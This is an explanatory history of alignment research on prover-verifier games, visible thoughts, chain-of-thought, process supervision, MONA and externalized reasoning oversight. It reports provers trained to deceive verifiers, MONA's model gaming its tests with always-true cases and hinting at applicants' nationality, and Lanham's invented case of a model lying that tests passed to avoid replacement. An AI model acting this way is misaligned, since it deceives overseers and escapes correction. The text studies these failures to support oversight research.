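
The first task was the binary erasure channel, with a prover that chose among 16 tokens. The verifier quickly learned that "0" meant no, and by about 400 training steps it had learned the full protocol of answering yes only to a "1".

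The second task, FindThePlus, used 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels, each containing one 3 × 3 plus sign in either color. The verifier could process only small parts of the image, and the prover's message determined which parts. The message was a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converted into positions for four viewing windows. It then judged the color of the plus from the contents of those windows. The paper describes red as the positive class, but its figures show the prover arguing for blue.

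| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Recall, game | Recall, cooperative | False cases rejected, game | False cases rejected, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Further-trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Optimized messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Further-trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Optimized messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

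Anil and colleagues label the last two columns "precision", but the cooperative verifier's score of 0.0 there must be its specificity, the share of false cases that it rejects, which the captions mention. Half of the cases are true and this verifier accepted all of them, so its precision can't be below 0.5. A specificity of 0.0 means that it accepted every false claim that the attackers made.

The perfect scores on the erasure channel show only that training can find a convention for using evidence the prover cannot fake. The verifier never sees the bit, so it would accept any "1" it received, and only the rules stop the prover from forging one. In FindThePlus, the prover can send any position, and the verifier has to check the image there. When the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its position. When it didn't, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like one,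 and the verifier rejected the claim.

The FindThePlus figures are also the best that Anil and colleagues got. They trained from four random starting points and reported the best run. Because the verifier's performance fluctuated during training, they also picked the point when it did best against the optimized messages, which is one of the tests in the table. So the game can produce a robust verifier for this task, but we can't tell from these results how often it would. The cooperative verifier is also a weak comparison, since it had never encountered a deceptive message and was bound to be vulnerable to one. It is still a useful warning, because a developer who looked only at accuracy in training could easily have trusted it.

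### Checkable by whom?

The proofs in these experiments had to be checkable by one particular network, the verifier, and no person had to read them. The messages in FindThePlus were lists of numbers with no meaning outside the pair of networks that used them. In the other task, the prover's tokens got their meaning during training or from the rules. The researchers could see where the verifier was looking only because they had restricted its windows to sliding over the image at a fixed zoom. They did this to make the pictures clearer, and training also worked without the restriction.

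Anil and colleagues mention natural language as a possible channel, and suggest that a verifier designed to resemble human perception might lead to proofs that people could interpret. They tested neither idea, though OpenAI researchers trained language models on a version of the game in 2024. A human verifier would bring new difficulties, since people make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly.

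Both tasks already had an obvious method of checking answers, and Anil and colleagues left problems with no known checking method to future work. Training the verifier also required correct answers. The researchers warned that a system deployed before its training had reached an equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

Anil and colleagues compare their game with debate, which has two arguers where theirs has one. In their reading, Irving and colleagues expected opposing debaters to make the verdict robust, whereas Anil and colleagues wanted to use their game to discover methods of proof. They felt closer to a line of debate research, described by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in 2020, into which forms of human argument lead most reliably to true conclusions.

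With no opponent to point out a lie, the verifier must detect it alone, using what it has learned from earlier lies. This arrangement is convenient after training because the verifier needs no second expert. But it suits a network, which can practice on thousands of false claims, much better than it suits a person.

The game also trains a prover to deceive. This hardly matters when the prover is lying about colored pluses, but in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn that training powerful systems to be persuasive, even toward other AI systems, could lead to the manipulation of people.

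### One message and no questions

Anil and colleagues were inspired by interactive proofs, but their verifier receives a single message and decides without asking questions. They acknowledge that this is closest to NP, where the verifier checks a written proof, and suggest that a prover could get around the limit by sending a small network that answers the verifier's questions.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a further limit in the theorem. It assumes a verifier that can never accept a falsehood, and any problem with such a verifier is in NP, even if the verifier may ask questions. The color-blind woman's procedure wouldn't qualify, because a liar can pass by luck. Once errors are allowed, equilibria and valid proof systems no longer match exactly. In one of their examples, the verifier accepts every true claim and accepts any false claim with probability at most 5/8, which counts as a valid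 proof system under the usual looser definition. But the prover can still lower its loss by switching to messages that get more false claims accepted, so the pair is not at an equilibrium. The 2021 losses are also averages over many problems, so a verifier may do well on average while accepting falsehoods in rare cases, whereas soundness has to hold in every case.

Their protocol, called nip, scores both players on their worst cases and lets them exchange several messages. They proved that its equilibria, in an approximate sense, are exactly the valid interactive proofs. In one experiment, the networks had to decide whether two small graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, had the same structure. The verifier could choose a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers trained under nip became almost perfect. Verifiers trained under the 2021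 rules did not improve because they could not question the prover.

In a harder experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and had them judge whether short Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The verifier's accuracy rose by around 11% under nip compared with a verifier trained alone, and nip also did better than the 2021 protocol. A different training recipe also greatly improved the lone verifier, so the gain depends partly on how well that verifier is trained. The researchers trained for average performance instead of the worst case that their theorem requires, and they warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

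Other researchers went back to writing the verifier by hand. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer to a fixed program. For 12 and 18, the model would answer 6 and supply the multipliers −1 and 1. The program checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. The equation means that any number dividing both 12 and 18 also divides 6, so no larger answer is possible. No prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer past this check, so a user can rely on each accepted answer, which a high average score doesn't allow. An ordinary model got 99.8% of the answers right but proved none of them. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. When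 those examples also included intermediate steps, it was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.7% of the time. Someone must still write the checking program and prove it sound, which is easy for common divisors, but no one knows how to do it for a question like whether a dam will pay for itself.

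## Teaching language models to write down their thoughts, 2021 to 2022

In November 2021, three months after the prover-verifier paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI alignment, offered $1.2 million for a very large collection of annotated fantasy stories as part of its Visible Thoughts Project. Language models could by then write fluent English, unlike those available to researchers in 2018, but they gave no reasons for what they wrote. MIRI hypothesized that training a model on examples of people thinking in writing would teach it to produce "visible thoughts" and so make it easier to understand. The training might also make the model more capable, though MIRI said this was not the goal.

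### A dungeon master who thinks in writing

The stories were text adventures, in which a player types what their character does and a dungeon master, who runs the game, describes what happens next. AI Dungeon, an online game, already used language models as the dungeon master. MIRI chose this setting because language models were unusually good at writing English paragraphs, and because a reflective human author can say a fair amount about why a scene goes the way it does.

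MIRI's example takes place at a magical academy under attack by zombies. The player's character is walking to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, when they hear a distant shout. The player asks what it was. Before the dungeon master replies, the author writes down the dungeon master's thoughts: a student called Morven has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire. Lior knows Morven's voice and that Morven is a Fire mage, but doesn't know about the zombie. The player reads only that Lior thinks it sounded like Morven and hopes the Academy isn't about to burn down.

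Authors marked several kinds of thought:

| Kind of thought | Marking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events inside the story ("Watsonian") | Plain text | Lior will worry that Morven is about to start a fire |
| The story as a story ("Doylist") | (Parentheses) | The shout is there to introduce the main plot |
| Facts to remember | [Square brackets] | Morven is a Fire mage |
| The author's own progress (optional) | {Braces} | This scene is going nowhere, so back up and rethink |

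The names come from Sherlock Holmes. A later guide for authors, MIRI's *Visible Thoughts Project*, explains them with the question of why Holmes and Watson ran into a thief in an alley. Watson would say the thief was walking back from the pub, while Arthur Conan Doyle would say his characters were stuck and he needed to give them a clue.

MIRI wanted thoughts that shaped the story, not explanations added afterwards. The two people who wrote its sample took turns, with one writing a thought and the other writing the story text from it. If the thought left too much out, they noticed immediately.

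A full story, or "run", would have about 1,000 steps, each with around 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story and a short action by the player. A run would therefore be about 300,000 words long and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed that it would need about 100 runs, which is 30 million words and some 20 years of one author's time. It offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs, and another $1 million to anyone who could show they were able to produce 100 more. The larger prize works out at about 3 cents a word, and one reader pointed out that most publications paid writers two or three times as much.

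### Predicting the thought, then the story

With the dataset in hand, MIRI planned to retrain a large existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, to work in two modes:

1. Given the story so far, including the earlier thoughts, the model predicts the next thought.
2. Given the story so far and one new thought, the model predicts the next piece of story.

Training would reduce the log loss in both modes. Log loss, the measure from the 2021 game, is here applied to the probability that the model gives to the words the author wrote. The finished model would alternate between the modes, writing a thought for its operators and then a passage for the player.

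The model would read only the latest part of the story. A machine learning researcher objected that language models at the time could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, perhaps five steps out of a thousand, and that many short runs would teach a model more than a few very long ones. MIRI's side replied that authors would find long stories easier to write, since a zombie plot, for example, has barely started after 100 steps. It added that MIRI would happily pay for shorter complete runs.

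MIRI proposed two tests of whether the thoughts gave people real access to the model. In one, an untrained observer would read the thoughts and try to predict what happened next in the story, and occasionally explain why something had happened. In the other, someone would edit a thought and check whether the story changed as intended. If they turned Morven into a Water mage, for example, Lior ought to worry about a flood. If Lior still worried about fire, the story would not be following the thoughts.

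Editing the thoughts is the more demanding test, because thoughts could predict a story without influencing it. But even a model that passed both tests could have arrived at its thoughts by some process that they don't describe. MIRI acknowledged this and left open how the model produced its thoughts internally. It called its aim less ambitious than that of Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that directly examines what happens inside a network.

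### Thoughts that carry the work

One reader asked how the project related to Ought, whose experiments with splitting questions into smaller ones had a similar aim. The reader said that the thoughts in Ought's designs help solve the task, while those in MIRI's might be annotations that the model learns to predict and that nobody checks for relevance. The model could produce the thoughts and the story in unrelated ways, in which case people could learn nothing about the story from the thoughts.

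Another reader replied that the thought is a rationalization only if the model writes it after the passage, since a passage written second is conditional on the thought. This answers only part of the objection. Writing the thought first allows it to influence the passage, but the second mode also reads everything that came before and could ignore the new thought. By contrast, a worker in one of Ought's trees who has to add up the cost of a dam has only the answers from the level below, and so must compute the total from them. MIRI's editing test would have shown whether its thoughts affected the passages, and researchers began to run similar tests on real models in 2023.

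A third reader doubted that even people could tell original thoughts from ones invented afterwards. They suggested hiding the original thoughts in a finished run, paying another team to write replacements, and asking judges which were original. If the judges couldn't tell, a dataset of such thoughts might not make models much easier to understand.

### What came of the project

Many alignment proposals assumed that AI systems would have thoughts people could read, for example so that overseers could spot early signs of deception. MIRI wanted evidence on whether modern systems could be made to work that way. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time and wrote the announcement, said he didn't have much hope for such proposals or for any other plan he knew of for a good future. He also wanted to offer a large prize because MIRI was short of people who could run projects without constant supervision,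 and the prize might attract some.

MIRI had already tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021. Soares thought training on written thoughts could plausibly improve a model's abilities, for instance by keeping its stories coherent, and MIRI's policy was to start such work in private. MIRI made the project public because the private attempt was too slow, other groups were publishing related results, and the likely gain in capability looked modest.

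In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial run, which had 266 steps and earned its writers $5,320. In March 2023 it withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new runs at $10 a step, half the rate it had paid for that run. It stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had found neither the dataset nor the people it hoped for, and the field had moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful more than two years later. The newsletter mentions no released dataset or trained model, and neither seems to be publicly available. As far as the public record shows, MIRI never tested its hypothesis.

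### Players of a text adventure get there first

By the time MIRI announced the project, people had been getting GPT-3 to reason in writing for more than a year. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists 2020 threads from the forum 4chan in which players of the text adventure AI Dungeon got the model to work through problems in character, including one where it did arithmetic. Its early examples also include Twitter posts dated 17 July 2020. Another user reported that year that GPT-3 did better with an "internal monologue" in parentheses, the punctuation MIRI later chose for its Doylist thoughts.

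Researchers asked models to write out their working before giving an answer. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* (Andresen, 2026) compares the model's output to the scratch paper people need for a long multiplication, much as Levy and colleagues compared it to a whiteboard.

Researchers then took up the idea, and each of the best-known papers asked for less human help than the one before.

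In *Show Your Work*, published at almost the same time as MIRI's announcement, Nye and colleagues (2021) trained models on examples that spelled out the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". To add 48 and 37, the model would write that 8 plus 7 is 15, put down the 5 and carry the 1, and then add the tens. This was close to MIRI's plan, except that the researchers chose tasks where a program could write the thoughts. A reader of MIRI's announcement had suggested the same shortcut, starting with something like long division before paying authors to write thousands of pages.

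Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to reason step by step without any further training. They put eight worked examples before a word problem, and a large enough model imitated the style and reasoned its way to an answer. Small models got no benefit because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did no better than asking for the answer alone, which is some evidence that the models used the steps to work out the answer rather than just to explain it, at least on problems like these.

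Later in 2022, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues prompted the model without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer.

| Paper | What people supplied | Test | Correct without written steps | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Training examples with the steps written out | Calculating the value of a polynomial | 32% | 51% |
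| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | Grade-school word problems | 18% | 57% |
| Kojima and colleagues | Five words | Simpler arithmetic word problems | 18% | 79% |

In each row, the same model got many more answers right when it wrote out its working. The rows use different models and problems, so they don't show that five words work better than eight examples. The figures for Wei and colleagues come from PaLM, a very large Google model that they added in a later version of the paper, and those for Kojima and colleagues come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. MIRI had expected to need 30 million words to teach models the habit of writing out their working. Models had already picked up much of it, presumably from the textbooks, forums and homework help in their training data.

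### Readable because it was useful

MIRI had treated extra capability as a possible side effect of written reasoning, and at first as a reason for secrecy. But developers adopted written reasoning because models that thought in English got better results. Nobody had to persuade them, whereas most safety measures have drawbacks that give a developer in a hurry a reason to skip them. Andresen calls this an extraordinary piece of luck, since until then more capable models had generally been harder to understand.

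It was lucky that the models' written reasoning was readable. Developers who were using it to get better answers had no particular reason to keep it readable if something else worked better.

The new reasoning also covered only part of what MIRI had wanted to see. The steps in a word problem are like Watsonian thoughts, in that they concern the events in the problem. MIRI had also asked for Doylist thoughts, about what the storyteller was trying to do and what the player was probably thinking. An overseer worried about deception would care most about these, because a system has to consider what a person believes in order to mislead them. A model doesn't need to write Doylist thoughts to work out the age of Shawna's father, so a gain in accuracy on arithmetic gave little reason to expect them.

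And none of the scores in the table depended on whether the steps were right.

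## Supervising each step instead of the outcome, from 2022

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which used the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of a system people could trust before it had run. The essay placed AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based supervision, which trains a system on how good its final results look, to process-based supervision, which trains it only on the steps it takes.

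A system can have clearly labeled parts and still be supervised by outcomes. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, contains three networks. The first turns the board into an internal state, the second predicts how a move would change that state, and the third estimates who is winning and which moves look promising. Training adjusts all three together to win more often, so the second network's output only has to help the program win. It need not describe any future position, even though the network looks like a model of the game.

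To build something at the process end, a designer has to split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own (factored cognition again), then train a component for each on human demonstrations or feedback. Ought sketches several systems in different versions, including an adviser for business decisions:

| Version | How the adviser learns what to recommend |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | It tries out trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and training strengthens whatever raised returns |
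| Process-based | It imitates decisions that a supervisor, with AI tools to help examine them, judges to be good beforehand |
| In between | It imitates decisions that people chose beforehand, but when several look equally good, a prediction of long-term results settles it |

Suppose the adviser could raise reported returns by booking next year's sales early. The outcome-based version would learn to do this if reported returns were its reward, while the process-based version would learn it only if the supervisor thought the proposal was a good idea.

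### Two reasons to supervise steps

Ought was more immediately concerned with which abilities AI would acquire first. Outcome data is plentiful for short tasks like keeping people watching videos, persuading them in a brief conversation or designing toxic molecules. It is difficult or impossible to collect for policy, long-range planning or alignment research. Systems trained on outcomes would therefore get better at manipulating people sooner than at helping them govern. If designers can break the long tasks into short steps, people can judge each step without waiting for the outcome.

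The other argument concerns cheating. Nobody knows how to write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on stand-ins such as ratings and sensor readings. It may be easier for a capable enough system to tamper with the sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job. If training never uses the measured result, the system gains nothing by faking it.

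The first argument works only if long tasks split cleanly into short ones, and Ought's earlier experiments with people had not settled whether they do. The second replaces one measure with another, because a system can also learn to exploit the supervisor's opinion of a step. The hope is that people misjudge a small step less often and less badly than a long plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun said almost none of their ideas were new, and gave Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any that were.

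### Would a process-based system stay that way?

Ought also argued that both approaches could be attractors, meaning that a system built one way tends to stay that way. This is easy to believe of systems trained on outcomes. The business adviser might have one component that estimates costs and another that makes decisions too cautiously. If a developer trains both together on returns, the first may learn to report costs 20% too low. The advice improves, but anyone who reads the cost estimates will be misled.

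The story for process is more elaborate. One component of an advanced system proposes changes and gives reasons for them, and it might propose this kind of joint training because the results would improve. Another component evaluates the proposal and rejects it, because every part is supposed to have a role that makes sense without reference to the overall goal. Ought admitted that this makes the "basin of attraction" (the range of conditions that lead a system back to the same state) look much narrower for process than for outcomes. The story also covers only individual systems and assumes a fairly bright line between components with a clear role and components without one.

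A reader on the forum agreed that such a rule would work, but asked why operators would add it when they would face strong pressure to train the whole system for results. One reason, given in another comment, is that a system that has learned only to get good results in training may behave badly in new circumstances, which would worry its operators even if they never thought about catastrophes.

The objection is stronger than the answer. Ought's evaluator weighs costs and benefits before it rejects the change, so its decision depends on how much it was told to value being understandable. Operators who fear new circumstances can also test results in more circumstances, which is again supervising outcomes. Ought's own account of the record also supports the objection, since researchers in both computer vision and language processing had replaced structured systems with ones trained end to end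 that worked much better.

The objector thought process-based systems might win for a different reason, their lower cost. The maker of a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and spread the cost of training them across many products. The networks would stay separate, but that wouldn't make the inner workings of either one understandable. Another reader doubted that process was easier to oversee than outcomes. Thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a system optimized for one known result, so limited human attention might be better spent on specifying the result.

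### Ought tries it on medical papers

Ought applied the idea to Elicit, its assistant for reading scientific papers. People who want to know whether iron supplements would help them can't easily check the answer by its outcome. They trust it if it was reached sensibly, by finding trials on people like them, discarding the badly run ones and combining the rest.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers built such a process. They wrote a program that called a language model several times, ran it on papers with known answers, found the step that had failed, rewrote it and tried again. A tool called ICE recorded the input and output of every call.

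One task was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo. The original program ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had the model answer from the top one. It got 14 of 48 papers wrong. All 14 trials had used a placebo, and the ranking step had missed the passage that showed this most clearly. The developers then added two methods. One followed the way they read such papers themselves, listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. The other asked the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

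The records showed that nearly all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph. The method that copied human reasoning repeatedly concluded that the answer was unclear because participants might have guessed which group they were in. Nobody could have learned this from the final scores. This supports making the steps visible, but it is weaker support for the idea that they should resemble human ones. A crude rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well on this task, with 94%, but described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases.

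| Task | Test cases | Original program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

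These are real gains on small samples (65% of 20 papers is 13). Extra steps did not always help. When the model assessed how well participants stuck to the treatment, selecting paragraphs better raised accuracy to 61%, but then pruning the selection lowered it to 54%. The best program skipped the pruning and showed the model examples of good answers. The developers also had the right answer for every paper and used it to decide which step to fix. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't test Ought's case for tasks where no right answers are available.

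Like Ought's trees of workers, a program of this kind can avoid MIRI's problem that the thoughts might not affect the story. Reppert and colleagues point out that if one model call has to answer using only another call's reasoning, that reasoning must be part of what causes the answer.

They didn't compare their programs with a model trained on outcomes. They expected that, without much better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

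Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), mainly because a company could raise money. The nonprofit sold the new company the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff to it and kept a stake. An independent board that included Paul Christiano and Owain Evans decided on the sale. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 researchers using the product each month. Ought had described Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition that supervised reasoning instead of outcomes, so the idea continued in a commercial product with the mission of scaling up good reasoning.

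### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Answers to math problems can be checked automatically, unlike the results of a literature review. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used such problems to compare the two kinds of supervision directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

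They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final number. The trace error rate is the share of problems with the right final number in which people found at least one wrong step. In one problem, for example, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One model correctly answered 12 after writing that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

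The researchers' most outcome-based method began by showing the model five worked examples. The model then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the researchers trained it on those that reached the right number, and they repeated the cycle. Their basic process-based method trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

They also trained reward models, networks that score a solution. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. A process-supervised one learns to predict whether the steps so far are right. People labeled its training data by marking the first serious mistake in a solution. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model's scores.

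| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose its answer | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
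| Outcome reward model's scores, no human solutions | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two approaches did about equally well on final answers, and supervising outcomes needed far less human input, one to four tokens per problem against hundreds. But the model trained on answers made many more reasoning mistakes that its answers did not reveal. The trace error rates are rough. Each comes from 200 problems, and the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters objected, or 31.7% if one objection is enough.

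Surprisingly, the model in the bottom row made nearly as few reasoning errors as the best one, even though, apart from the five examples, nobody had shown it a correct step or labeled a wrong one. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Apparently a network can more easily learn to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. So rewarding outcomes had accidentally produced something close to process supervision.

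Uesato and colleagues warned against relying on this outside mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a math problem, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good reasoning. But when the reward is a user's reported satisfaction, manipulation can be an excellent way to raise it. The experiment was therefore a weak test of Ought's worry, though it was a fair test of how to teach arithmetic.

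### Eight hundred thousand graded steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on a larger scale, using models built from GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labeled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make each label more informative, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer.

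The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. With invented numbers, if it gives 0.98 and 0.97 to the two lines of the correct solution about Shawna's father, the solution scores 0.95. If it gives 0.10 to "Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15" and 0.97 to the multiplication after it, that solution scores 0.10.

One fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer. The process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. They also used 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, published after they had assembled the model's training text:

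| How the researchers chose among 100 solutions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 72.9% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this is not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labelers, and small models were trained on identical sets of solutions with different kinds of label. Process supervision performed better at every dataset size. They explained the difference from the DeepMind result by scale: a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision does better as the number of step labels grows.

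Their explanation is about how much a reward model learns from each label, not about safety. Most solutions that a model writes to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label marking the whole solution wrong teaches the reward model very little, while a label identifying the incorrect line teaches it a lot.

### A safety argument that raised scores

The "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues reported a negative alignment tax for process supervision, meaning that it improved performance. At least in mathematics, this answered the objection that nobody would choose process supervision under commercial pressure. They also called process supervision inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, but they didn't test that. Their experiment used step scores only to choose among solutions from a fixed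 model, so it could not show whether training a model on such scores makes its reasoning more honest or easier to follow.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents the record score first and the alignment benefit second. Later work on step rewards kept that emphasis. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) begins with the difficulty of labeling steps. A common way to automate the labeling is to continue a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This costs little and works for algebra. But the label then measures results, so a step that misled people would get a high score if it helped reach the right answer.

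By 2025, some definitions of process supervision no longer involved a human judge. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical analysis, defines process supervision as revealing the true reward at each step (r₁, r₂ and so on) and outcome supervision as revealing only their total. In this analysis, process supervision is better because it gives more detailed information, regardless of whether a person could follow the steps.

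Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which train extensively on writing long chains of thought, used step labels less than this research might suggest, because their rewards depend mainly on the final answer. Ought's forecast that supervising outcomes would perform better has been fairly accurate.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to Ought's original concern in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They asked how to stop a system from learning a harmful plan that its overseer can't recognize as harmful.

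Under ordinary reinforcement learning, step rewards can still reinforce a step that looks harmless but sets up a large gain later, because training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. If the reward at step i is r(i), ordinary training favors the action that maximizes r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T), where T is the last step. MONA favors the action that maximizes r(i) + A(i), where A(i) is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still act on long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

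In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem, which left a loophole. For a program that decides whether a triangle has two equal sides, the model could write ten correct tests whose answer is always "true", and then code that always returns "true".

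The scheme gave the score for the tests a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. The numbers below are invented, but they follow that weighting:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total, which ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always "true" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

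Ordinary training favors the useless tests because they make the next step easy. MONA gives them no extra reward, so the model has no incentive to learn to write them.

The real experiment had this result over ten training runs with each method. The ordinary model earned more training reward than the MONA model but did worse on a hidden set of good tests. Both models came across the trick during training, but only the ordinary one adopted it. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

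In a second environment, the MONA paper tested approving a step according to what actually happened next. A model summarized a loan application, a frozen model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on that decision. The first model began cheating again by hinting at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA therefore rules out step labels computed from results, including several of the automated methods that had become popular for mathematics.

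MONA does nothing about cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that looks up the ten expected outputs, and a model that flatters its overseer would still win approval. MONA also gives up strategies whose value people can't see in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where experts at first took its 37th move for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play that move. Christiano accepted the same limit for Arthur in 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his essay as a forerunner.

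The MONA paper advises against using the method on today's systems, where developers can still catch and correct most cheating. It also concedes that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. In the programming test, the researchers could tell that this loss was worth accepting because they had a hidden set of good tests. A developer whose overseers can no longer judge the results won't have such tests, and will see only that the safer system scores lower.

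## Reasoning aloud as a means of oversight, 2022 to 2023

Ought wanted developers to build systems out of separate, readable steps. In August 2022, four months after Ought's essay, Tamera Lanham suggested working with the steps that language models already wrote when prompted. She proposed forcing a model to think out loud and using its reasoning as a channel for oversight. She set out the idea in *Externalized reasoning oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong that she wrote during a project for SERI MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers.

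She was mainly worried about models that pursue "convergent instrumental goals", such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off, which help with almost any other aim. Such a model could give excellent answers for as long as doing so served its goals, so an overseer who saw only the answers would have no warning.

In an invented example, a company uses a model to test its software and report to a manager. The model finds a serious bug and writes in its reasoning, "If I report this, they'll delay the launch and replace me, so I'll say the tests passed." It then reports that all tests passed. The report looks fine, and only the reasoning shows that the model lied.

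Lanham thought that overseers could rely on such reasoning under three conditions:

1. Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is authentic.
2. Developers can create models that pass those tests.
3. Overseers can use the reasoning to catch or prevent behavior they disapprove of.

### What counts as authentic

Lanham admitted that her idea of authenticity was vague. She wanted it to cover whatever an overseer needs in order to trust that no disapproved reasoning has gone unnoticed. Her standard has these parts:

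- **Complete.** If the thought of being replaced influenced the report, the text includes that thought.
- **Straightforward.** The words mean what they appear to mean and carry no hidden message.
- **Causally responsible.** The model reports what it does because of what it wrote, and had not already settled on the report.

Authentic reasoning can be wrong, so the mistaken solution about Shawna that ends in 75 can meet the standard, while correct working added to a remembered answer of 45 can't.

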